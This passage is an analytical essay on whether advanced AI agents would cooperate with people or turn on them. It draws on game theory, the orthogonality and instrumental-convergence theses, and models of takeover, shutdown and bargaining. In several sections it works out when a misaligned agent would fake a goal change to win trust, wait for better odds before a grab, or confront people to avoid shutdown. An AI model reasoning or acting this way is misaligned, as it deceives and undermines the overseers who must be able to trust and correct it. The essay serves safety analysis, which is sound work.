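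When players could see that they had the higher score, the odds that they would open with cooperation fell by almost 80 percent (a drop of about 12.5 percentage points in probability), and they fell further when the gap in scores was wider. As a result, the players with lower scores earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds, while those with higher scores did not gain significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues think the more intelligent players did not trust their partners to understand why cooperation would be worthwhile in the long run.

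They found something similar in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people would rather meet than not but prefer different places. Players who knew they had the higher score insisted on their preferred place more often, but they didn't get it more often, because the pairs coordinated less. When the experimenters made the payoffs more unequal, the higher scorers gave way instead. These were small differences among students, but they suggest that a gap in ability can undermine cooperation even when the abler player has nothing to gain from that.

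### What human players cannot show

Experiments on people compare individuals who differ in intelligence but have much the same basic motives. Nearly all of them feel some sympathy and guilt, and all have spent years in families, schools and jobs where cheating has consequences. The results can therefore show how greater intelligence affects someone who already has human motives, but not whether it would give those motives to an agent that lacked them.

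The range of intelligence is also narrow compared with the possible gap between a person and a future AI system, and a trend among students may not continue that far. The players also had no power over one another beyond the moves of the game, so they could not seize a partner's earnings or prevent a partner from retaliating. An agent with such options would face different payoffs. The stakes were small too, with Proto's students taking home about £20 each. Direct tests of reasoning models, which a later section covers, remove the need to generalize from people to software, but their results would still have to be extended from small stakes to large ones.

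### Intelligence and final goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end.

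The case for the thesis starts from the different roles of these abilities and goals. A chess program searches through possible moves, predicts where they lead and picks the one with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the program will use the same search to find ways to lose. Improving the search makes the program better at winning or losing, depending on the scoring rule, but gives it no reason to replace that rule. Likewise, an agent that became better at predicting people's behavior could use that ability to help or deceive them.

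An intelligent agent might examine its own goals, but it would need a standard to judge them by. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a machine that wants only to produce paperclips and is thinking of switching to thumbtacks. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities rather than a single skill, and a utility function scores outcomes by how well they serve an agent's goals.) The machine hasn't switched yet, so it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and the old one will probably win.

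Miller and colleagues also imagine a person pleading with such a machine as it prepares to turn their atoms into paperclips. The person could point out any mistake in its arithmetic, but otherwise the only argument that would matter to it is that sparing them would eventually produce more paperclips.

The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom said "more or less". A very simple system can't represent a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which goals are possible, not which ones developers will give their systems. It allows for a brilliant agent that cares deeply about people as readily as one that cares about paperclips. Language models learn from human writing, so training may well produce greater ability and more humane goals together, but that would be a result of the training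 method, and a different method could produce one without the other.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have a more fundamental objection. If cruelty is wrong as objectively as seventeen is prime, a highly intelligent agent should be able to discover that. Some realists add that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. On this view, an intelligent agent that fully understood what it was doing to its victims would have a reason to stop and some motivation to act on it.

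The objection needs both steps, because discovering that something is wrong would change the agent's behaviour only if the discovery also motivated it. Many philosophers, following David Hume, deny that a belief can motivate without an existing desire. If they are right, an agent could know every moral truth and use that knowledge only to predict what moral people will do. Moral truths also might not require the agent to cooperate with the people who built it.

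Even if the realists are right about motivation, Bostrom can reply that an agent with irrational desires could still be very good at getting what it wants. Derek Parfit, who thought that some desires are irrational in themselves, imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner who schedules all his operations for Tuesdays. An AI agent that ignored moral truth might be irrational in the same sense, but that would not make it less dangerous. The realist can keep the link between reason and morality by making moral insight part of the definition of intelligence, but then a system could outwit everyone without counting as intelligent.

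### A partner whose goals we do not value

It is hard to imagine playing against an agent with truly alien goals, because people tend to credit the other player with feelings like their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, devised what he called the true prisoner's dilemma to get around this. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity can produce only by working with a machine from another universe. The machine cares solely about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it can use the substance to make them. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys part of the supply. The two will never meet again. These are the results, with the human outcome first:

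| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The payoffs are the same as for Bill and Rose and their caps, except that the unit is now a billion lives for one player and a paperclip for the other. Most people would be uneasy about taking both caps and leaving Rose with none, so they don't really rank that outcome first, and for them the caps game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, almost anyone would rather save 3 billion people and leave the machine with nothing. The machine feels no pain at the loss, so there is nobody to pity. Even a sense of fairness seems to favour defecting, since letting a billion people die for the sake of two paperclips doesn't seem a fair compromise.

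The example removes sympathy, guilt and fairness from the decision, which makes it easier to see how the machine would view it. The machine cares as little about human lives as we do about its paperclips, so telling it how many people are at stake would not change its choice. If we feel no urge to cooperate with the machine, we have no reason to expect a clever machine to feel any urge to cooperate with us.

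The game is formally the same, because the payoffs in the usual version already include any concern for the other player. Defecting is still the dominant action, and a billion more people still die if both sides defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky did not conclude that humanity should defect. Both sides would still gain from an arrangement that held them to cooperation, as long as it works on a partner that cares only about paperclips.

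### Changing goals in order to be trusted

Miller and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent might make itself trustworthy by giving up some or all of its original goal, because doing so can serve that goal. In their example, a paperclip-making AI expects its programmers to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It will make more paperclips if it keeps running with both goals than if the programmers shut it down.

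Such a change in goals makes sense only if the agent expects it to serve its old goals better, the agent cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly see its goals.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose the partner moves first, after inspecting the agent's goals. If the agent cares only about its own payoff, it will answer cooperation with defection, because 3 is more than 2. The partner foresees this and defects, and each gets 1. Now suppose the agent gives itself an aversion to betraying anyone who has cooperated, strong enough to take 2 points off the value of doing so. Betrayal is then worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to the agent, which is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating, so it will return cooperation. It will still answer defection with defection. The partner therefore does better by cooperating, and both get 2, which is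 a point more for the agent even by its original standard.

If the agent had instead begun to value the partner's payoff as much as its own, it would have cooperated whatever the partner did. A selfish partner could then defect and get 3, leaving the agent with 0. To get a selfish partner to cooperate here, the agent needs a goal that makes its own cooperation conditional on the partner's.

Miller and colleagues point out that the agent would do better still if it could fake the change. In the example, an agent that fakes successfully gets 3, because its partner cooperates and it then defects. If the partner detects the fake, the agent gets 1. With a probability of detection *d*, faking yields 3 − 2*d* on average and a real change yields 2, so a real change is better only when *d* is above 1/2. An agent might also make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old goals. The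 argument therefore depends on whether others can reliably tell what an agent's goals are, and greater intelligence could make the agent better at both hiding and proving them.

The power to edit goals could weaken trust in other ways. People often keep their word to protect their reputation, but an agent that has broken a promise could rewrite itself to win back the trust of future partners, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Some changes would also help an agent at others' expense. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get at least that much. But if both have made this change, they won't agree and will both get nothing.

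An agent that takes on new goals may later trade them away. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that become allies and agree to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. After two agreed changes, the paperclip maximiser is opposed to paperclips. A concern for human welfare that an agent adopted to gain trust could disappear in the same way. The agent could guard against this by refusing any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. However, this rule would protect those original goals, so it might not reassure the people whose trust the agent wanted.

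Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's goals would partly depend on whether it was intelligent enough to see the advantage of changing them. In an extreme case, many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources and cannot agree to limit the competition, so any agent that devotes slightly less of itself to winning over its peers dies out. The survivors end up with nearly the same goals, whatever they began with. However, those goals would suit the peers whose favour the agents needed, and those peers might not include people.

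The objection weakens a strong version of the thesis, in which any level of intelligence can go with any goal in every environment. It doesn't affect a weaker version, in which almost every such combination is possible in some environment. Miller and colleagues accept that the thesis fully applies to an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, because that agent would have no need to change its goals. Their argument gives people some reason to hope that an agent will have trustworthy goals while it still depends on them and they can check what it wants. They would have no reason to expect it to adopt such goals once it no longer needed their trust.

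## What the agent gains by cooperating and by defecting

Suppose one agent wants to prove a mathematical conjecture, another wants to restore a rainforest, and a third wants to make paperclips. All three could do more with extra money, electricity and computing power, and none could do anything after someone switched it off. Each also has a reason to stop a programmer from changing its goal. The third agent, for example, would make fewer paperclips if a programmer changed its goal to making thumbtacks.

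Resources, continued operation and unchanged goals are therefore instrumental goals for all three. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to pursue them. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. If it is right, people can predict some of what an agent will try to get without knowing its final goals.

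Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but most file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost everything else they want. Similarly, an agent with no fear of death could stop people from switching it off because being off would interfere with its goals. It might not mind losing one copy of itself, since Bostrom points out that software can duplicate itself easily, and the agent needs only something with its goals to keep running. It might let an operator delete one copy but resist a small edit to the goals of all of them.

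These shared needs cause conflict. The mathematical agent has nothing against people, but they use electricity that could run its computers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved math problem, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

Their own model divides the universe into regions. The agent values each region according to its final state and tries to maximize the total. It can also collect resources in one region and spend them in another. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, but could build solar panels there that would eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a cheap lunch. They prove that the agent can add it to its other plans without lowering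 the total, provided that it borrows only idle resources. The total goes up if the extra energy makes a better plan possible in another region. An agent that is indifferent to people therefore has no reason to leave them alone, and may have a reason to take resources from their region.

But the model contains only one agent. The people in the region can't bargain or form alliances, and the model can represent their resistance only by making actions there use more resources. The proof shows that free resources are worth taking, but most resources people live on are not free, because somebody would defend them.

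### Cooperation as an instrumental goal

An agent that needs computer chips could try to seize a factory, but it would then have to run the factory and find its own suppliers. Buying the chips will usually be cheaper. Division of labour and a reputation for paying bills help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that trade and collaboration are convergent instrumental goals and that intelligent systems would therefore have to become ethical.

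A reputation can make honesty profitable even for an agent that doesn't value it. Suppose an agent earns 10 a month from a client and could overcharge once for an extra 30, with a 40 percent chance that the client finds out and leaves. If the contract has twelve months left, overcharging puts 120 at risk and loses the agent 48 on average, so it does better to charge the right price. With three months left, the average loss is only 12, so it gains by overcharging. The loss would be larger if the client warned other customers. But a reputation is useful only while the agent needs partners, so it does little to deter a defection large enough that the agent would no longer need them.

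The instrumental convergence thesis implies that an agent will want resources, but doesn't settle whether it will trade for them or take them by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by force. To predict what a particular agent will do, we have to estimate how much it would gain from each option.

### The comparison

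Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much an AI expects from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Let *p* be the agent's own estimate of its chance of winning, and *u* the value that it places on an outcome. The agent does better by cooperating if

*u*(cooperation) > *p* × *u*(victory) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(defeat).

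Suppose an agent can either cooperate and receive a tenth of all resources, or try to seize everything, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, as a paperclip maximiser roughly would, a tenth is worth 0.1 to it and everything is worth 1. Trying to seize everything then has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which is three times the value of cooperating. The agent therefore defects, even though it has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing.

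A second agent can do most of what it wants with a tenth of the resources. It values a tenth at 0.8 and everything at 1, so it would be indifferent between a guaranteed tenth and an 80 percent chance of everything. The grab is still worth 0.3, but cooperation is worth 0.8, so it cooperates. The two agents have the same abilities and opportunities, and neither cares about people. They differ only in how much they would gain from the other nine tenths.

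The agent's choice also depends on how bad it considers defeat. If the first agent considered defeat as bad as victory is good, at −1, the grab would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the agent would cooperate. If people intend to retire or retrain an agent whatever it does, cooperation is worth about as little to it as defeat. Even a weak agent is then dangerous, because a very small chance of victory makes a grab worthwhile.

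Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same comparison in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They focus mainly on attacks by one AI on another. They expect an AI to strongly prefer victory to peace, because a surviving rival could interfere with its plans or attack later. Peace will probably be better than a failed attack, which wastes effort and may leave the attacker without its trading partners. But if the penalty for failure is small, they expect the AI to attack even when its chance of winning is low.

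Their analysis also suggests that an AI is less likely to attack if it has several rivals or is unsure whether it is ahead of them. It would have to beat every rival to get its way. If it has a 70 percent chance of beating each of three rivals, and the contests are independent, it has only a 34 percent chance of beating all three. It also has more potential attackers to defend against.

### Attitudes to risk

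Economists call an agent risk-neutral if it values resources in proportion to their amount, so it cares only about the average result of a gamble. A risk-averse agent values each additional unit less than the last and will accept a lower average for greater certainty. A risk-seeking agent values each additional unit more than the last. For example, if it valued all resources at 1 and a tenth of them at only 0.01, it would prefer a 2 percent chance of getting everything to a guaranteed tenth.

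When defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, an agent defects as soon as its chance of winning exceeds the value that it places on cooperating:

| Agent | Value of a tenth | Choice at a 5% chance of winning | Choice at 30% | Choice at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-seeking** | 0.01 | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **Risk-neutral** | 0.1 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Risk-averse** | 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

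Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AIs that might be able to threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He thought that Omohundro's drives made such systems less threatening than an analysis of very powerful AIs would suggest, because their attempts would be less likely to succeed and they would therefore have less motive to try. If developers could not make AI robustly safe, Shulman suggested, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. He later proposed risk-averse preferences as a safety technique. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* cites Shulman's 2010 paper when making the converse point, that risk-seeking preferences make an agent more willing to fight.

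Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows how much difference risk aversion could make. In its example, a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Forethought then considers an AI with the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

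where *w* is its wealth in dollars. This function rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. At $394 it has already reached 0.98. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their word, an offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.98, or just over 0.5. A 50 percent chance of the entire universe is worth 0.5, so the AI narrowly prefers the offer.

An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would also accept an affordable offer. It would be almost risk-neutral about ordinary gambles of about $1,000, but would still cooperate for about $3.94 million. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because a very cautious AI might choose a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 percent chance of getting $394 honestly.

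Larger payments can strengthen this protection only up to a point. In Forethought's example, the AI's utility never exceeds 1, so the offer can never be worth more to it than its chance of being paid. If the AI thinks it is 95 percent likely to win and people are only 90 percent likely to pay, it rebels however much they promise. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be this confident and mainly recommends the approach for the less powerful systems that come before them.

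Trust matters just as much for an agent with modest wants. The second agent in the earlier example valued a tenth of all resources at 0.8, but only if it was certain to receive them. If the agent thinks people have only a 30 percent chance of honouring the arrangement, cooperation is worth 0.24 to it, less than the 0.3 from a grab. It will cooperate only if it puts that chance above 37.5 percent. An agent that is satisfied with little may therefore still try to take more in order to protect what it has.

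### Waiting for better odds

An agent's chance of winning can rise if it becomes more capable, makes more copies of itself, or gains control of systems that people can no longer run without it. Suppose the chance rises from 0.3 this year to 0.9 next year. The risk-averse agent will then get 0.9 by grabbing and 0.8 by cooperating, so it will defect even though its goals haven't changed.

The risk-neutral agent would already gain from a grab this year, but it may do better by waiting. Let *s* be the probability that the agent reaches next year with its goals intact and the opportunity still open. Ignoring anything it earns in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9*s* and grabbing now is worth 0.3, so waiting is better whenever *s* is above 1/3. Both agents may therefore behave well for now, as would an agent that sincerely wanted people to prosper. An observer would learn very little from a year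 of good behaviour about which of the three agents they were dealing with.

To learn more, researchers would have to observe the agent when it believes that defecting would succeed. This is difficult to arrange safely, and an intelligent agent may suspect a test. That suspicion offers some protection, as Forethought points out, because an AI that thinks an apparent opportunity might be a trap will be less confident of success.

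An agent that expects to lose its chance has little reason to wait. If a developer replaces its models every few months, *s* may be well below 1/3, in which case the risk-neutral agent does better by acting at once. Frequent replacement could therefore bring an attempt forward, though an earlier attempt would be more likely to fail. It would not lead the risk-averse agent to make an attempt, because that agent prefers 0.8 to 0.3 as long as people let it keep its tenth. If replacement would take away the tenth too, the agent again has nothing to lose.

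### When people may switch the agent off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that people might shut down. The agent earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. The probability that people permanently shut it down at each step is *p*, which earlier stood for the chance of winning. The agent values later rewards less than earlier ones. Its discount factor, *γ*, is the value today of one unit of reward at the next step, so a patient agent has a *γ* close to 1.

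If the agent cooperates, each future step counts for *γ*(1 − *p*) times as much as the one before, because the agent discounts it and might not survive to see it. The rewards add up to

1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If the agent confronts people, it pays a cost *C*, earns nothing at that step, and then runs forever without interference. This is worth

*γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*.

The agent confronts when the second figure is larger. Saklakov's examples give these results:

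| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The patient agent in the first row would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 percent risk. The impatient agent in the last row faces a 50 percent risk at every step but wouldn't confront people even if doing so carried no penalty, because it would still have to give up one step's reward for a future it hardly values. Without a penalty, an agent would confront people if its discount factor were above *γ* = 1/(1 + √*p*), which is about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk.

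Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If they know that the agent loses nothing by confronting them, they will shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. If the agent would lose by confronting them, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. But Saklakov warns that people who suspect an agent of hostile intentions may strike first, even when it has none.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, that attempting one lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount, and that the risk of shutdown never changes. The agent therefore gains nothing by waiting, so it confronts people at the first step or never. Real agents would usually have to consider failure. Suppose that an attempt lowers the patient agent's payoff by 1 and that people shut the agent down if the attempt fails. The attempt is then worth 99 times the chance of success, minus 1, which exceeds the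 50.25 from cooperating only if the chance of success is above about 52 percent. In Saklakov's version, where success is certain, the same agent confronts people at the first step.

In this model, the agent's only reason to take over is to avoid shutdown, since it earns no more per step afterward than before. If the patient agent's risk of shutdown were one in 10,000 per step, cooperating would be worth 99.02 and confronting at most 99, so it would remain peaceful even if it lost nothing in the conflict. People could in principle prevent a confrontation by promising to almost never use the off switch, but they would give up much of their control by doing so. The promise would not be enough if the agent also wanted their resources. If a takeover doubled its reward per step, confronting would be worth 198 before subtracting any losses from the conflict.

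Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will confront people by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. The formulas don't support so strong a conclusion, because in them the choice depends on how much the agent would lose through confrontation. The paper also relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a broad class of environments, the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. But "most" here means most of the reward functions that someone could write down, and developers don't choose among those at random. Saklakov also gives the aligned agent an effectively infinite penalty for confrontation, so it never confronts anyone by definition. The model is most useful for identifying which quantities matter, and it suggests that patience, which makes an agent more useful for long projects, also means that the agent loses more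 if it is shut down.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Powerful parties with different goals often live alongside each other without a decisive fight. Brennan-Marquez argues from examples in nature and human society that they mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimming somewhere else is less trouble, and most people never think about plankton.

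Brennan-Marquez sees no reason to expect that greater ability would make a superintelligent AI favour destroying its competitors. The AI would be much better at this than any animal, but it would also be better at avoiding competitors and at finding ways to work with them. People don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, partly because they can't explain the job to an ant, but an AI could explain a job to a person.

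The argument shows that power alone doesn't imply aggression, but it gives less support for his conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely. Most pairs of species have little to do with each other, so counting them provides little evidence about pairs that need the same land or energy. Making every option easier also doesn't guarantee that the balance between them stays the same. An agent chooses the option that is best overall, so if removing people goes from extremely hard to trivially easy while they still occupy useful land, the best option may change.

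When one party is far stronger, each of these peaceful outcomes depends on a different condition. Mutualism requires the weaker party to offer something the stronger can't get more easily another way. Farmers look after bees because pollinating crops by hand is expensive, and they might stop if a cheap machine did it better. Avoidance requires fighting to be worse for the stronger party than going around, which is plausible if the weaker party can still do serious damage or if the resources they both want are plentiful elsewhere. Indifference protects the weaker party only if the stronger one's projects don't damage what the weaker one needs to survive. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have harmed many rainforest species they were indifferent to.

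The case for conflict also needs more support than it often receives. Svarc, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, criticises a paper by Herman Cappelen and colleagues for failing to substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. One gap in such arguments is how much the AI would gain from conflict. In a forum discussion titled *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could face almost no risk of serious trouble from humanity while using less than a trillionth of its resources. If sparing people takes so few resources, the outcome may depend on whether the AI has even a slight preference for their survival or for their death.

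This reasoning works only if the AI has such a preference and the preference is for something people would recognise as a good life. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI with many humanlike preferences would probably not treat people well. Such an AI might keep a version of humanity while pursuing strange variants of human motives such as curiosity. The commenter also concedes that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict, so the calculation is most reassuring about an AI too powerful for anyone to threaten.

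### Comparative advantage

Even an agent that is far more productive than people at everything can gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in one day an agent can write 100 programs or make 20 repairs, while a person can write one program or make two repairs. The agent gives up five programs for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a program. If the person makes one repair for the agent in exchange for two programs, the agent gives up two programs instead of five, and the person gets two programs in the time it would have taken them to write half of one.

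Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to reap such gains. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading only with not trading. A much stronger agent could also take the resources the person lives on.

In a day, the person makes two repairs and receives four programs. The agent would have had to give up ten programs to make those repairs itself, so it gains six by trading. Now suppose the land and energy that support the person could instead run a fifth of another copy of the agent, and that this fifth would write 20 programs a day. The agent would then gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading. The person can't change this by asking for fewer programs, since even two free repairs a day would save the agent only ten. If the land and energy could run only a twentieth of a copy, taking them would yield five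 programs a day, and trading would be better.

Comparative advantage therefore protects a weaker party only when its work is worth more to the stronger party than the resources that keep it alive, or when taking those resources would cause the stronger party large enough losses to make up the difference. The first condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve. Even peaceful trade doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live. In the first case, the person could never earn more than ten programs a day, because above that price the agent would make the repairs itself. If the person had to buy land and energy in an open market, the agent could outbid them, because it would be willing to pay up to 20 programs a day for the same resources.

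The second condition may hold even when people are too weak to defend themselves. An agent far stronger than people might still have rivals as strong as itself. If they punished theft by refusing to trade with the thief, the agent could lose more by taking a person's land than the land was worth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list this kind of sanction among the possible consequences of a failed attack. But the rivals would need a reason to punish theft from people, who may have little to offer them in return. If the rivals could divide the land among themselves, they might gain more by joining in the theft.

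## Why agents that both lose by fighting may still fight

The comparison between grabbing and cooperating treated the terms of cooperation as fixed. In one example, an agent attacked because it had a 30 percent chance of seizing everything and would have received only 10 percent in peace. The attack left everyone else with 70 percent on average, minus whatever the fighting destroyed. They would have done better to offer the agent 30 percent, and the agent would have accepted if fighting would have harmed it. A full explanation of the attack therefore has to include why nobody made that offer.

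In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war will be costly. Both have a reason to look for a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without the losses. Fearon argued that many familiar explanations of war show only why fighting might look attractive to a leader, not why two rational leaders would fail to find a settlement they both preferred.

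### The bargaining range

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Their expected total from fighting is 0.8, whereas a peaceful split gives them 1. Both therefore do better by settling than by fighting if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, since B then gets more than 0.3.

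In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and the fight costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, both prefer any share *x* for A such that

*p* − *c*A < *x* < *p* + *c*B.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. These costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so if an agent expects to gain an enormous amount by winning, the same physical damage counts as a much smaller cost and the range is narrower.

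The result depends on the agents' attitude to risk. Suppose that both are risk-seeking and value a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Fighting is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that, and B needs about 0.55. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split can give both agents as much as they expect from fighting. Fearon thought that few leaders had such preferences, though Hitler may have been an exception. Nobody knows how common they will be among AI agents.

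The result also assumes that the parties can divide the prize, which they can't do with a throne, for example. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery, which avoided internal wars. A lottery would also help the two risk-seeking agents. If it gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 and otherwise gave it to B, it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is more than either expects from fighting. But as Clifton points out in an example about a holy site, the loser of the draw has no reason to give up the prize unless something binds the loser to the result.

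Clifton builds on Fearon's list of the causes of mutually harmful conflict and applies it to advanced AI. Agents may hide information that bears on the outcome of a fight, be unable to make promises the other side can believe, make binding promises that clash, or have preferences that make fighting less bad for them. Clifton argues informally that, with a few implausible exceptions, the first three causes cover every case in which agents that maximise expected utility end up with an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative.

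### Hidden strength

Now suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and a fight still takes 0.1 from each side. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight over. A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so it will let A have up to 0.9. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will fight if A demands more than 0.5.

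A can therefore demand 0.5, which either kind of B will accept, or it can demand 0.9 and risk a fight. If it fights a strong B, it expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Let *w* be the probability that B is weak. The risky demand is better for A when

0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.5, or *w* > 1/3.

If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the risky demand is worth 0.6 to A on average and the safe one 0.5. A will then make the risky demand, accepting an even chance of a fight for the chance of a better settlement. A's reasoning is sound, and both sides may agree about what would happen if a strong B fought.

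A strong B could try to prevent the fight by telling A that it is strong. But a weak B would say the same, because it would keep 0.5 instead of 0.1 if A believed the claim, so A learns nothing from it. Fearon found this pattern in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

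A signal of strength is believable only if a weak party would not want to send it. In the example, a weak B gains 0.4 by pretending to be strong, so it would have to lose more than 0.4 by sending the signal. States often signal by mobilising troops or staking their reputation in public, because a state that is reluctant to fight is also reluctant to take such steps. However, these steps can themselves start the war they were meant to prevent.

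Both sides may also overestimate their chances. If A and B each expected to win with probability 0.8, each would demand at least 0.7 and no split would satisfy them. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would arrive at the same estimate, so a disagreement of this kind must come from information that one side has and the other lacks. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate by explaining its plan, because the plan would then have been less likely to work. (Real agents may also disagree because they reason badly, which Fearon's argument sets aside.)

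If agents could prove their strength, much of the problem might disappear. A strong B would have little reason to withhold proof, so A could assume that any B that offered none was weak. With several levels of strength, the strongest reveal themselves first, then the next strongest have nothing to gain from hiding among the rest, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if agents can't prove their strength, or can't do so without also exposing a weakness or a secret.

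### Promises that nobody can rely on

Agents that know everything about each other may still be unable to settle because they can't make believable promises, even ones that would leave everyone better off. This is called a commitment problem. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Both players would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but neither can trust an unenforced promise.

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the victim of a successful ambush won't be there to retaliate. Repeated dealings protect a cooperator only if the cooperator survives the first betrayal with enough power to respond.

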